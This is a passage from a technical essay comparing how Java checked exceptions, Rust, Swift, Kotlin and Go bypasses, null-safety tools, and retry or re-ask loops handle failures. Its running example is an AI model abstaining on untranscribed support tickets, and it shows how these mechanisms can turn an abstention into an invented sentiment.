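Programmers also commonly catch a checked exception and throw an unchecked one in its place, so that no caller has to catch or declare it. In the 32 projects, 1,034 handlers did this to `IOException`. Kery and colleagues found the same practice across GitHub, where a fifth of the exceptions that programmers converted to another type became a plain `RuntimeException`.

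Wilson and others count such conversions as ways of ignoring the exception, but the failure remains visible. If the desk's integrator converts `AbstentionException` in this way, the next untranscribed ticket will interrupt the program unless something catches the new exception. The run may end early, but nobody will mistake the result for 50 neutral customers. However, the compiler will no longer warn anyone who calls the method later.

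### What happens without compulsion

Bad exception handlers in Java aren't enough evidence that forcing programmers to respond to exceptions causes bad handling. We would also need to know what the same programmers would have written if the compiler had let them ignore the exception. No study has tested this directly, but a few comparisons come close.

C# resembles Java but has no checked exceptions. De Pádua and Shang analyzed seven C# projects alongside the nine in Java, and their figures for each project give these medians:

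| Type of handler | Java, median share of catch blocks | C#, median share of catch blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Only displays or logs a message | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Returns null | 4.2% | 7.0% |

If compulsion were the main reason for lazy handlers, Java should do worse than C#, but it does somewhat better. With so few projects, the differences could be chance. The difference in general handlers is much clearer. In each C# project, between 46% and 91% of the catch blocks caught a general type, and even the lowest share was above that of any Java project. De Pádua and Shang think this is because Java's compiler and editors list the specific exceptions that a call can throw. A C# programmer has to find them in the documentation or catch everything. Giving abstentions their own name in the code is useful because a handler for `AbstentionException` can hardly be meant for a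 lost connection.

The Java projects also had far more catch blocks for their size, which the percentages do not show. They had about 60 per 10,000 lines of code, of which 6 were empty. Excluding a Google library with 628,000 lines and only 30 catch blocks, the C# projects had about 14, of which 2 were empty. So the Java code had about three times as many empty handlers for its size and more than four times as many non-empty ones. This is roughly what we would expect if requiring programmers to respond to exceptions makes them both handle more and swallow more. But the projects were not randomly assigned to languages, and a database framework may need more handlers than a screenshot tool.

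Earlier, Cabral and Marques (2007) compared 16 Java programs with 16 for .NET, the Microsoft platform that C# runs on. They found that handlers on both platforms were rarely specific enough to recover from an error. Typically the handlers logged it, notified the user or shut the program down. By this measure, Java's checked exceptions made little difference, since recovery was also rare on .NET, which doesn't have them.

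De Pádua and Shang compared exception handlers within Java, which avoids the differences between languages. They compared handlers for unchecked exceptions, which programmers write by choice, with handlers for other exceptions. Three of the 17 bad patterns they looked for were significantly rarer in the voluntary handlers, and they suggest that programmers write these handlers only when they understand the exception. Empty handlers weren't among the three patterns. That counts against the idea that programmers leave handlers empty because the compiler forces them to write one, although nine projects may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

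Programmers' own accounts suggest that they pay attention to exceptions when the language forces them to. *An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs* (Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik, 2015) surveyed 154 developers, and 43% said they used exception handling partly because the language required it. The paper also describes an earlier interview study with 15 developers, in which novices neglected exceptions until the language forced them to act or the system failed, and disliked being forced.

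### Error codes that nobody has to read

An uncaught exception in C# stops the program. Today's AI abstentions are easier to miss, because they usually arrive as a field or a sentence that the program can ignore. The closest parallel is the error code in C, a number that a function returns to report a failure. A C program can discard that number, and by default it continues as if the call had worked.

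In *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues (2008) measured how often this happens in the Linux operating system by building a tool that traced 34 common error codes through all of its file systems and three major types of storage driver. Of 9,022 calls that could return one of these codes, the code was discarded in 1,153 (13%). The researchers checked the reports by hand and removed 39 false alarms. Their standard was generous, since any `if` statement that mentioned the code counted as a check, even if it then did nothing useful.

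This 13% is close to the 12.4% of catch blocks on GitHub that are empty, but the figures measure different things, so the similarity doesn't show that forcing programmers to respond makes no difference. The 13% counts only outright omissions, as a share of all calls that can fail, and some of the other 87% must have had poor handlers. The 12.4% is a share of catch blocks and leaves out all the Java code that passed its exceptions on. In the nine well-known Java projects, where both catch blocks and passed-on exceptions can be counted, empty blocks were about 3% of the total.

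When a Linux computer restarts after a crash, a file system that keeps a journal uses it to repair the disk. Gunawi and colleagues found that the function in charge of this recovery discarded the error code for failed writes, and they simulated disk failures to confirm that the errors disappeared. In the Linux server software for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, the function that writes data to disk ignored every error code it received. A client computer could send a file to the server to be saved and receive no report that the disk had failed.

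Two of their findings are relevant to SDKs. Calls between file system modules discarded 15.8% of error codes, compared with 6.2% for calls within a single file. Programmers seem to be less careful with code that someone else maintains, and an integrator who calls a provider's SDK is always in that position. Most of the omissions also weren't slips. In 871 of the 1,153 cases, at least half of all calls to the same function ignored its error code. The researchers suspect that developers often ignored an error because the file system had no way to recover from it. A compiler error would have made those developers write some code in response, but they still wouldn't have had a way to recover.

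The Linux figures probably understate the problem, because the tool didn't look for error codes that a program saved and then overwrote. *Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues, 2009) extended the analysis to these codes in four Linux file systems.

### Whether bad handlers do harm

Most of these studies counted code that looks wrong. Whether it causes failures is a separate question, and the answers conflict.

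*Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects* (de Pádua and Shang, 2018), a later study by the same two researchers, is the best attempt to link handlers to defects. It covered Hadoop, Hibernate (a database library) and Umbraco (a C# system for managing websites). For every source file with exception handling, the researchers recorded whether someone had fixed a defect in it after release. They first predicted this from the file's size, complexity and change history, then tested whether adding 17 bad handler patterns improved the prediction.

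The patterns improved the model's fit a little, from 0.33 to 0.35 for Hadoop, from 0.21 to 0.23 for Hibernate, and from 0.09 to 0.18 for Umbraco, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Only four of the 17 patterns had a significant link to defects in any project, and the empty handler wasn't one of them. Handlers that only displayed or logged a message were linked to more defects in two projects. A 10% increase in such handlers went with a 0.8% rise in the probability of a defect in Hibernate and a 2.9% rise in Umbraco.

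Catching a general exception had a stronger link to defects in Umbraco, but that result combines general handlers with the number and size of catch blocks, which were all correlated. It may only show that files with a lot of exception handling have more defects. The researchers don't claim that any pattern causes defects, and difficult code could easily lead to both hasty handlers and bugs. In Hibernate, files that wrapped exceptions in another type had fewer defects.

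Ebert and colleagues searched the bug databases of Eclipse and Tomcat, a web server, and identified 220 bugs that stemmed from exception handling. Only two came from empty catch blocks and three from general ones, while 57 arose because no code handled the exception and 74 because the code in a handler was wrong. In ten cases, a developer fixed a bug by adding an empty catch block.

The 57 missing-handler bugs are some evidence for forcing programmers to handle exceptions, but they occurred in Java, which already requires programmers to catch or declare checked exceptions somewhere. Many of these bugs therefore probably involved unchecked exceptions or handlers in the wrong place.

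The survey results differed from those of the database search. Of the 113 developers who described exception-handling bugs they had fixed, 19 mentioned empty catch blocks. One described exceptions that someone had "caught too early allowing the program to proceed with invalid data," which sometimes corrupted the stored data as well. Developers may overstate how common the most annoying bugs were. But the database search is biased too, because it looked for words such as "catch," "exception" and "throw," and a swallowed exception leaves no message to quote. The desk's manager, if they reported a problem at all, would write that the sentiment chart looked odd, and this search would miss the report.

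A count of empty catch blocks can also miss blocks that contain code but still ignore most errors. In many places, Tomcat caught every `Throwable`, rethrew two very serious kinds of error and silently dropped the rest.

The main evidence on outages is a 2014 study of distributed systems by Ding Yuan and colleagues. According to de Pádua and Shang (2017), it linked three patterns to catastrophic failures: an empty handler, a handler that contains only a "TODO" comment, and a handler that catches too much and then shuts the system down. De Pádua and Shang found all three to be fairly rare in the 16 projects they studied. The two results are compatible, because an investigation of major failures can show that a bad handler brought down a system but not how many similar handlers never did any harm.

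The compiler also doesn't check that a handler does everything it should. *Exception-Handling Bugs in Java and a Language Extension to Avoid Them* (Weimer, 2006) reports over 1,200 bugs in 4 million lines of Java, in which code that compiled failed to clean up after an exception, for example by leaving a file or connection open.

### When an empty handler is reasonable

Some empty handlers are correct. All 32 projects in the study by Monperrus and colleagues had empty handlers, and the researchers read dozens of them to see why. In one typical case, a program sets its network port to 8080 and then tries to read a different number from a configuration file. If that fails, it keeps 8080. Other programs try a better method and stay with the simple one if the better one isn't available. The researchers conclude that an empty handler is appropriate when the program as a whole is still in a correct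 state.

Eclipse's Java tools, which account for half of the empty catch blocks in de Pádua and Shang's nine projects, look better when comments are taken into account. Monperrus and colleagues counted 423 empty catch blocks in an earlier version, and all of them had comments. In iText, a library for PDF files, 43 of 118 did. A comment shows that someone made a choice, though not necessarily a good one. In another part of Eclipse, a handler that discards any failure of a background sort has the comment "ignore," with no reason given.

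The defense also covers loops, where one faulty item shouldn't stop the others. This justifies moving on to the next ticket in the nightly run after an abstention, but not saving a sentiment for the ticket that failed. Port 8080 is a setting that the program's author is free to choose, whereas "neutral" is a claim about what a customer felt. Once that claim is in the database, the program is no longer in a correct state, even though it runs normally.

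### The argument over checked exceptions

Programmers have argued about checked exceptions for most of Java's history. The Java specification, as quoted by Monperrus and colleagues, says that compile-time checking "aids programming in the large." Joshua Bloch, who wrote a standard guide to Java, recommends checked exceptions for conditions from which the caller can recover and unchecked ones for programming errors. Robert C. Martin, a well-known author on programming, recommends unchecked exceptions throughout.

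Anders Hejlsberg, who led the design of C#, left checked exceptions out of the language. He objected that programs calling a library stop compiling when a new version declares one more checked exception. He also objected that a method that relies on several subsystems has to declare the exceptions of all of them, until its author resorts to `throws Exception`. Bruce Eckel, the author of a popular Java textbook, objected that the compiler requires a handler while the programmer is still working out the main logic, so the programmer writes a placeholder and forgets it. Supporters of C#'s approach add that a program that stops with a clear error is easier to repair than one that continues with bad data.

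The evidence supports parts of this. The 525 methods in Scarab fit Hejlsberg's argument about scale, and the 10% of catch blocks on GitHub that only print a stack trace fit Eckel's account. Forgotten placeholders seem to be less common in mature projects, where de Pádua and Shang (2017) found that only 12 of nearly 11,800 catch blocks contained nothing but a "TODO" or similar comment. A code editor could also insert a placeholder that stops the program, which would remove much of the danger.

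The point about clear errors holds only if nothing catches the exception. In the C# projects, most handlers caught nearly everything, so a handler written for a different problem could easily catch an unchecked exception. The check is partly meant to break old programs when new exceptions are added. If an SDK starts to report missing evidence separately, the desk needs to know that its code doesn't handle the new outcome, though perhaps not on the day of an urgent security update.

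Java programmers haven't settled on whether to use checked or unchecked exceptions. Of the 32 projects, 15 defined more checked exceptions than unchecked ones, 12 did the opposite, and 5 defined equal numbers. Asaduzzaman and colleagues found that most developers on GitHub who create their own exceptions extend `Exception`, which makes those exceptions checked. The developers of Eclipse's Java compiler, who presumably know the language very well, defined 19 unchecked exceptions and 3 checked ones.

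Monperrus and colleagues distinguish a team that defines a checked exception for its own program, and so has to handle it itself, from a library's author, who makes every user handle it. Many users work around that requirement, as the 1,034 converted `IOException`s show. The distinction matters for model providers because their SDKs are libraries. By Bloch's rule, an abstention over a missing transcript should still be checked, because the desk can recover by finding the recording. But an integrator writing a quick script to try out the model has nothing to recover, and would probably convert the exception or accept whatever handler the editor suggests.

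## What programmers do with option and result types

Rust, Swift and Kotlin appeared after Java programmers had spent years arguing about checked exceptions. All three have option or result types, or something close to them, but they also have bypasses, which are short constructs that take the value out without handling the other case. A bypass is usually even quicker to write than an empty `catch` block. Whether it loses an abstention depends on what it does when there is no value.

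### Bypasses that stop and bypasses that substitute

Some bypasses stop the program when the value is absent. Others carry on with something else in its place:

| Language | Stops | Carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | `unwrap()` or `expect("message")` | `unwrap_or_default()` uses the type's default value |
| Swift | `value!` or `try!` | `value ?? x` uses x, and `try?` turns an error into `nil` |
| Kotlin | `value!!` | `value ?: x` uses x |
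| Java | `Optional.get()` | `orElse(x)` uses x |
| Go | No built-in form | `value, _ := f()` discards the error |

If the support desk's integrator uses a bypass from the middle column, a ticket with no transcript interrupts the run before the program can save a sentiment. With most bypasses in the last column, the program saves a sentiment even though there is no transcript.

The integrator may not even have chosen the substitute. In Rust, `unwrap_or_default` returns zero for a number and an empty string for text. If the desk stores sentiment as a score from −1 to +1, an abstention becomes zero, which means neutral, although the word "neutral" appears nowhere in the code. Go can do something stranger:

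```go
type Sentiment int

const (
    Positive Sentiment = iota   // 0
    Neutral                     // 1
    Negative                    // 2
)

sentiment, _ := classify(ticket)
```

A Go function that fails usually returns the zero value of its result type along with the error. Here the underscore discards the error and `sentiment` is 0. Because "positive" is first in the list, 0 means "positive", so the desk records 50 customers as happy.

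Go programmers can also ignore an error without writing the underscore. JetBrains' *Common Mistakes to Avoid When Handling Errors in Go* warns that a program can call a function whose only result is an error and discard that result. A separate tool, *errcheck*, reports such calls, but it doesn't report uses of the underscore, which it treats as deliberate, or errors that are stored in a variable and overwritten before being read. Rob Pike, one of Go's designers, warned in a 2017 *proposal* that a check for unused errors in Go's standard toolset could be "very noisy", because programmers often know that a particular call can't fail.

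Swift's `try?` discards the reason for a failure, so the desk would get the same `nil` for "no transcript" as for "no customer speech". Jordan Rose, who did most of the work on `try?`, calls it "a mistake from start to finish" in *Swift Regret* (2021). He would rather programmers call a function that logs the error first, which takes more typing, as he thinks it should. He still defends `try!`, because a programmer sometimes knows that a call can't fail with the given inputs and needs a way to tell the compiler.

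"Stops" also means different things in different languages. A failed `value!` in Swift ends the whole process. A Rust panic normally ends its thread, which may stop the whole program or only one worker among many. In Kotlin and Java, the bypass throws an unchecked exception, which any general handler further up can catch and suppress. Because Java programmers write so many catch-all handlers, `Optional.get()` is less certain to stop a program than `value!`.

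In Haskell, programmers normally have to write a branch for the absent case of an option type, and the functions that skip it have a bad reputation. *Verifying the Option Type with Rely–Guarantee Reasoning* (Yoo, Ernst and Just, 2024) contrasts this with Java, Rust and Swift, where a program may unwrap a value without checking it. If a Java team replaces a nullable reference with an `Optional` and calls `get()` on it unchecked, an absent value crashes the program with a `NoSuchElementException` instead of a `NullPointerException`. According to Yoo and colleagues, `Optional`'s designers accept that it is inherently no safer than null, but they hoped the extra syntax would make programmers less likely to forget the absent case.

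### How advice against crashes can favor silent substitutes

*Error Handling*, an official Rust guide, recommends that a program stop for a bug, such as reading past the end of a list, and report or retry after an error such as a missing file. In *Using unwrap() in Rust is Okay*, Andrew Gallant, a prominent Rust developer, similarly accepts `unwrap` in tests, in examples, and wherever a panic would mean the program has a bug. The integrator should therefore handle a missing transcript, as under Bloch's rule for Java exceptions.

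Others are stricter. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that libraries should never use functions that can panic, which would rule out `unwrap` in an SDK. The rubric of the *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) marks down `unwrap` and `expect` in production code, along with "magic sentinels", ordinary values such as −1 that a program uses to signal failure. "Neutral" is a worse sentinel than −1, because −1 would look wrong in a column of sentiment words.

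Some advice prevents crashes but not false entries. thai-lint's *Unwrap abuse linter* searches Rust code for `unwrap` and `expect`, with an option to treat test code differently. Its suggested replacements include the `?` operator, `match`, `unwrap_or` and `unwrap_or_default`. An integrator who picks one of the last two clears the warning, but the program then records a false entry where it would have crashed.

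Java programmers get similar advice. Stuart Marks, who worked on the design of `Optional`, recommends other methods over `get()`, and Yoo and colleagues give `orElse(default)` as an example. Their review of more than 40 sources also found writers who advise against `orElse`, and the sources disagree about whether to always call `isPresent()` before `get()` or never do so. A default is harmless when it is a real setting, like the port number 8080 in the earlier example, but a rule based only on avoiding crashes doesn't distinguish such a setting from an invented sentiment.

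### How often programmers use each kind

The most detailed count for Rust comes from a bachelor's thesis, Lucena (2025), *Análise Estática da Propagação de Erros em Rust*. Lucena collected about 3,500 repositories, mostly popular ones, but could analyze only 112, partly because many didn't compile with the version of Rust that her tool needed. For each project she counted the places where the code could panic and the errors it ignored:

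| Per project | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible panics | 22.9 | 8 | 301 |
| Ignored errors | 1.1 | 0 | 22 |

The large gap between the table's first and second rows probably overstates how strongly Rust programmers who skip an error prefer to panic. The first row includes assertions and explicit panics as well as `unwrap` and `expect`. The second is too narrow, because Lucena gives only two patterns for an ignored error: an empty `Err(_)` branch in a `match` and an `if let` that does nothing. Neither would match `unwrap_or_default()`, so the table can't show how often programmers substitute a value.

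Lucena doesn't give separate figures for test and production code. She required every project to compile with `cargo build`, which normally leaves out test functions, so much of the count may be production code. However, when she read the three projects with the most possible panics, she found `expect` in automated tests, in code that should never run, and in code that loads settings. Programmers had often checked the value before calling `unwrap`. Some uses were less defensible, including a few next to comments in which the programmer promised to clean up the code later.

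On average, 74% of the Rust functions that dealt with errors passed them on to their callers instead of using a bypass. Projects that passed on fewer errors tended to have more functions that could panic (a correlation of −0.46), and Lucena suggests that many programmers use `unwrap`, `expect` and assertions instead. She also read the five projects that ignored the most errors and found that programmers rarely dropped an error completely. More often they replaced it with a generic message, which at the desk would turn three useful reasons into "classification failed".

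Kotlin programmers routinely use `!!`, the bypass that stops the program if a value is null. *On the adoption, usage and evolution of Kotlin Features on Android development* (2019) examined 387 open-source Android apps written wholly or partly in Kotlin. Of these, 339 (about 88%) had used `!!` at some point, with a median of 16 occurrences per app. Safe calls, which return null if the value is null, were only slightly more widespread, with 348 apps and a median of 28 occurrences. The apps were small, with a median of about 4,000 lines of Kotlin and Java. The researchers didn't separate test code, and they counted every `!!`, including those where the value can never be null. They found some that a safe call or the `?:` operator could replace, but following that advice would again exchange a crash for a null or a default.

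There seem to be no comparable counts of bypasses for the other three languages. *How Swift Developers Handle Errors* (2018) analyzed 78,760 Swift files from 2,733 repositories and found that handlers that catch any error were common, much as in Java. Developers mostly used Swift's error handling for failures in libraries and rarely defined their own error types. That pattern fits an integrator calling an SDK fairly well, but it doesn't show how often the integrator would write `try!`.

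For Java, Yoo and colleagues built a checker that proves whether every `Optional` contains a value when the program reads it. It found only 13 previously unknown bugs in more than a million lines of open-source code. Reading an empty `Optional` throws an exception, and because the resulting crash is easy to find, projects with good tests may have fixed most such bugs already. Programmers do run into the exception, since a GitHub search for its name together with "Optional" returned 2,830 results.

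Research on Go describes the consequences of mishandled errors more than their frequency. In *Don't Panic*, Olivieri and Negrini describe errors in blockchain software that crash a service and others that let it continue in an invalid state.

### What happened when companies made null checks compulsory

Uber and Meta added compulsory null checks to large Java programs and published crash figures. Java's compiler doesn't distinguish references that may be null from those that can't be, so both companies wrote tools that do. Programmers mark the values that may be null, and the tool rejects code that uses one without a check. This resembles an option type, but it works on existing code.

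Uber's reason was practical. A crash in its app can stop a rider from requesting a trip, and a corrected version can take weeks to reach every phone. Its tool, NullAway, runs on every build of the Android apps and blocks any change that causes a warning. Banerjee, Clapp and Sridharan (2019), in *NullAway*, examined every null-pointer crash that the apps reported over 30 days. After the crash system had merged identical reports, 100 distinct ones remained:

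| Cause of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| Library code without null markings | 64 |
| Programmers had overridden the check | 17 |
| Something changed the code or data after the check | 17 |
| Other | 2 |

NullAway spares programmers extra markings and false warnings by making some assumptions that don't always hold, such as that calling a method never changes any data. None of the 100 crashes came from such assumptions about the code it had checked. Null-pointer crashes made up less than 5% of all crashes in Uber's Android apps. The researchers acknowledge that this figure doesn't measure an improvement, because Uber had already used some null checker for over two years and had no earlier figures for comparison.

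The 17 overridden checks are the closest thing here to a study of bypasses in production. In 14, a programmer had called a function that works like `unwrap` and crashes if its argument is null. In the other 3, an annotation silenced the warning. According to Banerjee and colleagues, most of these programmers had either wanted to adopt NullAway quickly and never returned to the code, or had wrongly believed that something else in the program ruled out a null. An integrator whose test tickets all had transcripts is likely to make the same mistake about abstentions.

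However, crash reports include only the bypasses that cause crashes. If another programmer at Uber had passed NullAway's check by replacing a null with an empty string, any harm would have appeared as a wrong value on somebody's screen, and these data would not include it.

Model SDKs could cause failures like the 64 library crashes. NullAway assumes that unmarked library code never returns null, because the opposite assumption produced too many false warnings to be usable. If an SDK declares that a function returns plain text when it may return nothing, a checker that makes the same assumption won't warn the integrator.

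Meta (2022) reported that over 18 months, the share of the Instagram Android app's code that met the rules of Meta's own tool, Nullsafe, rose from 3% to 90%, and null-pointer crashes in production fell by 27%. Meta used other kinds of crash as a check on the trend. It doesn't credit the drop to the tool alone, because other reliability projects and the work of hundreds of engineers who used Nullsafe also contributed. Meta thinks the number of new crashes per release would be a better measure, since one widespread bug can distort the volume of crashes.

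A talk abstract, *Retrofitting Null Safety into Java* (2024), gives a larger reduction of 35% to 80%, but Meta's earlier report gives that range for individual product teams that had fixed the errors Nullsafe found. The 27% figure is therefore safer for a whole application. That reduction is modest for a change that covered most of the code, partly because the remaining unchecked code caused many of the most frequent crashes.

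Even that figure measures crashes, not correct handling. Meta illustrates its analysis with a method called `getOrDefault`, which returns a default if a string is null. Nullsafe correctly accepts the method, but it would still accept it if the string were a customer's sentiment and the default were "neutral". Nullsafe can also suggest quick fixes for simple violations, which Meta found "incredibly helpful". They probably were, but the ready-made exception handlers in Java editors are a reason to check what such a fix does with the missing value.

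Kotlin has built-in null checks, and Meta decided to move most of its Android code to it. *Kotlin @ Instagram* reports that null-pointer errors had historically caused more than two-thirds of Instagram's crashes. That figure explains why Meta wanted to move but doesn't measure the move's effect. Mixing the languages weakened the protection, because a value from Java code that isn't marked for nullability has a "platform type" in Kotlin, which the compiler lets a program use without a null check. In a separate post on the migration, Meta (2022) listed the resulting crashes as a disadvantage of leaving old code in Java. By the time of *Translating Java to Kotlin at Scale* (2024), Meta was working through roughly ten million lines of code.

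### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A stopping bypass can do a lot of damage in critical code. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, a large part of it stopped delivering pages, and the immediate cause was a call to `unwrap` in Rust.

Cloudflare gives each request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or a program probably sent it. A model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a file. A database query generates a new file every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, and the query began to return duplicate rows because it didn't specify which database to use. The new file had more than 200 features instead of the usual 60 or so, so it must have more than tripled, although Cloudflare also says that it doubled.

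The software that routes traffic had a limit of 200 features, because it reserves memory for them in advance. When the newer version read the file, the check correctly returned an error in a `Result`. The calling code used `unwrap` on that result, and the thread panicked. Visitors whose requests depended on the bot module got an error page.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. The panic message included the words "called Result::unwrap() on an Err value", but nothing about a file being too large. The network also kept recovering and failing every few minutes, because only some parts of the database had received the change and the query sometimes still produced good files. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page went down by coincidence.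 They stopped the bad files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software. Given the same bad file, it didn't stop but substituted a bot score of zero for every request and kept running. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use it noticed nothing.

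In this case the silent version did less harm overall, so shortly after 13:00 Cloudflare switched two of its services back to an earlier version of the routing software to reduce the damage. A bot score is a secondary feature, and most websites would rather do without it than go offline. But the error pages were obvious, whereas an unnoticed score of zero could have gone on blocking real visitors for days.

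A better response than either would have been to reject the oversized file, keep using the previous one and alert an engineer. Cloudflare's staff eventually did more or less this by hand, when they put a known good file into the queue. Cloudflare's listed follow-up work includes stricter checks on its own configuration files, more switches for turning features off, and a review of how its modules fail. It doesn't include a ban on `unwrap`, which wouldn't have been enough alone, since using `unwrap_or_default` instead might have given the new software the same fault as the old.

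### Is a visible bypass better than an empty catch block?

No study appears to compare the outcomes of bypasses and empty `catch` blocks directly. The published figures don't allow an indirect comparison either, because those for Java are mostly shares of all `catch` blocks, while those for Rust and Kotlin are occurrences per project. None of the figures shows whether the code later caused a failure.

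Bypasses such as `unwrap()` and `!!` are short, visible and easy to search for, which is the usual argument for them. But programmers evidently leave a lot of code in place that they could easily find. `!!` is in most of the Kotlin apps that researchers examined. A simple tool can find empty `catch` blocks too, and *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026) found that they remain a relatively frequent violation in open-source Java projects, although Google's Java style guide discourages them.

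A stronger argument is about code that nobody reviews. A program continues after an empty `catch` block but stops after a failed `unwrap`, so the easiest code to write in Rust produces an error that someone will see. The programmer has to write slightly more code to continue with a made-up value. This should lead to fewer false entries, though that is an inference from how the languages work, not a measured result. The argument doesn't apply to Go, where the easiest code lets the program continue, and it applies less to Kotlin and Java if a general handler surrounds the call.

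Whether stopping is better also depends on the program. A contributor to the discussion *How to handle errors in Swift when coming from a Java world* thinks a crash in a typical iPhone app isn't a serious problem, because the user can open the app again. That reasoning hardly applies to Uber or Cloudflare. The support desk's nightly run is closer to the iPhone app, since an incomplete chart does far less harm than an outage and nobody is waiting for the result at three in the morning.

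### The same ticket under three lines of code

In Rust, the desk's integrator could write any of these, and the compiler would accept all three:

```rust
// 1. Stop
save(&ticket, classify(&ticket).unwrap());

// 2. Substitute (neutral is the default sentiment)
save(&ticket, classify(&ticket).unwrap_or_default());

// 3. Handle
match classify(&ticket) {
    Ok(sentiment) => save(&ticket, sentiment),
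    Err(NoAnswer::NoTranscript) => queue_for_transcription(&ticket),
    Err(NoAnswer::NoCustomerSpeech) => record_missing(&ticket),
    Err(NoAnswer::Unclear) => send_to_person(&ticket),
}
```

The first version stops at the first ticket without a transcript. If the 50 such tickets are in random positions among the 1,000, it stops on average at about the 20th ticket (1,001/51). The chance that it gets through the first 100 is below 1%.

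| Code | Tickets with a saved sentiment | Unhappy customers on the chart | The 50 untranscribed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unwrap()` | About 19 | Roughly 4 of 19 | One causes a panic, and the program may not reach the rest |
| `unwrap_or_default()` | 1,000 | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | Recorded as neutral |
| `match` | 950 | 190 of 950 (20%) | In the queue for transcription |

The manager will immediately see that the first chart is useless, and the integrator will hear about it that morning. Probably no one will notice the one-point error in the second chart.

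The integrator learns from the crash that some tickets have no transcript, which they would not have learned from the second version. But the quickest fix is to change `unwrap` to `unwrap_or_default`, and an integrator in a hurry may choose it. The run will then finish every night, and a search for `unwrap()` will no longer find the line.

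## Retries, fallback models and default values

Looking again for a missing file won't create it, while retrying a dropped connection usually fetches the answer that the first attempt would have fetched. If a program retries after a model abstains, it may well get an answer even though the model has no more evidence than it had the first time, so the retry seems to the integrator to have worked.

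Suppose the support desk's model abstains on an untranscribed ticket with probability 0.9, and the program asks up to five times, stopping as soon as it gets a sentiment. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 41%,

or about 20 invented sentiments a day from the 50 tickets. Without retries there would be 5.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of an invented sentiment | Expected number among 50 tickets |
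|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 |
| 2 | 19% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 27% | 13.6 |
| 5 | 41% | 20.5 |
| 11 | 69% | 34.3 |

### When the attempts are not independent

The 0.9 may be an average over tickets with different abstention rates. For a given average, such differences can only lower the total. If the model always abstains on 45 tickets and always guesses on the other 5, the total stays at 5 however many retries are made. If it always abstains on 25 and abstains 80% of the time on the other 25, five attempts produce 25 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 17.

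A real model's chance of refusing seems to vary a lot from one prompt to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token). Depending on the model, only 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of decision. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 79% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance of refusal, about 69% of prompts would have produced mixed decisions within five tries, but only 24% did at the highest temperature. These were safety refusals rather than reports of missing evidence, so the numbers don't carry over to the desk. They do suggest that the figure of 20 is too high if the program simply repeats the request.

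*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) points out that a request repeated at temperature zero should get the same output. There is therefore little reason to retry at that setting, but integrators can't always choose it. Verma (2026) reports in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all reject temperature zero.

The total can also be higher than 20, because many programs add a message to each retry saying that the last output was wrong. If that message cuts the chance of abstaining from 0.9 on the first attempt to 0.5 on each later one, the probability of getting a sentiment within five attempts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 94%. That is about 47 of the 50 tickets. The 0.5 is an illustration, since Usman didn't test re-asking in PhantomFill.

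### Re-asking after a validation error

Instructor and Pydantic AI, two Python libraries for calling models, can add such a message automatically. They check the model's output against a schema written with the validation library Pydantic. If the output fails, they send the model the errors and ask it to try again. In the code in Instructor's *Validation and Reasking*, the new message begins "Please correct the function call" and lists the errors.

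There are good reasons to re-ask. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a loop of this type, with up to three further attempts, and 1,126 of 3,997 outputs failed validation. The most common fault was JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences, which has nothing to do with missing evidence. But re-asking isn't always the best remedy, since 48% of 681 wrapped outputs were valid once the fences were removed, and a line of code can remove them without another model call.

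Suppose the desk puts its original three-value schema in the prompt, and the model returns null for `customer_sentiment` because it cannot determine the sentiment. The validator in the same loop rejects the null, and the next request presents it as an error to correct. The loop ends successfully only when the model returns "positive", "neutral" or "negative".

An example in Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* has a similar flaw. The input is "Product: Pen, Price: -5", and the schema requires a price above zero. A model that accurately extracts −5 fails validation, and Instructor prompts it to fix the error. Any price that passes will be one the input doesn't contain.

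A validation loop would also reject a refusal in prose, like those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on Usman's untranscribed tickets. It would retry with an error message that reports invalid JSON but not the missing transcript.

More helpful error messages could make the problem worse. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends that a validator report where the failure occurred, what it found and what it expected. This is sensible when a program has a bug, but the desk's validator expects one of three sentiments, so its message would add nothing new about the customer. A repair prompt in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tells the model to infer every required field from the dialogue, even if its previous call was empty. This makes sense when the dialogue contains the values, but in the desk's program it would be an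 instruction to guess.

The number of attempts varies widely between tools. Instructor's guide gives a default of no retries. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, Pydantic AI allows one retry by default for the final output. Narrative's *Structured output retries exhausted* describes a data platform with a fixed limit of ten retries, or eleven attempts in total. If those eleven attempts were independent, the desk would get about 34 invented sentiments, as shown in the last row of the table.

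Pydantic also warns that retries at different layers multiply. If two output retries allow three attempts, OpenAI's SDK tries each request three times and the network layer tries twice, one question can lead to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests. But the SDK and the network layer resend only failed requests, and an abstention arrives as a success, so only three of the 18 give the model a chance to change an abstention into a guess.

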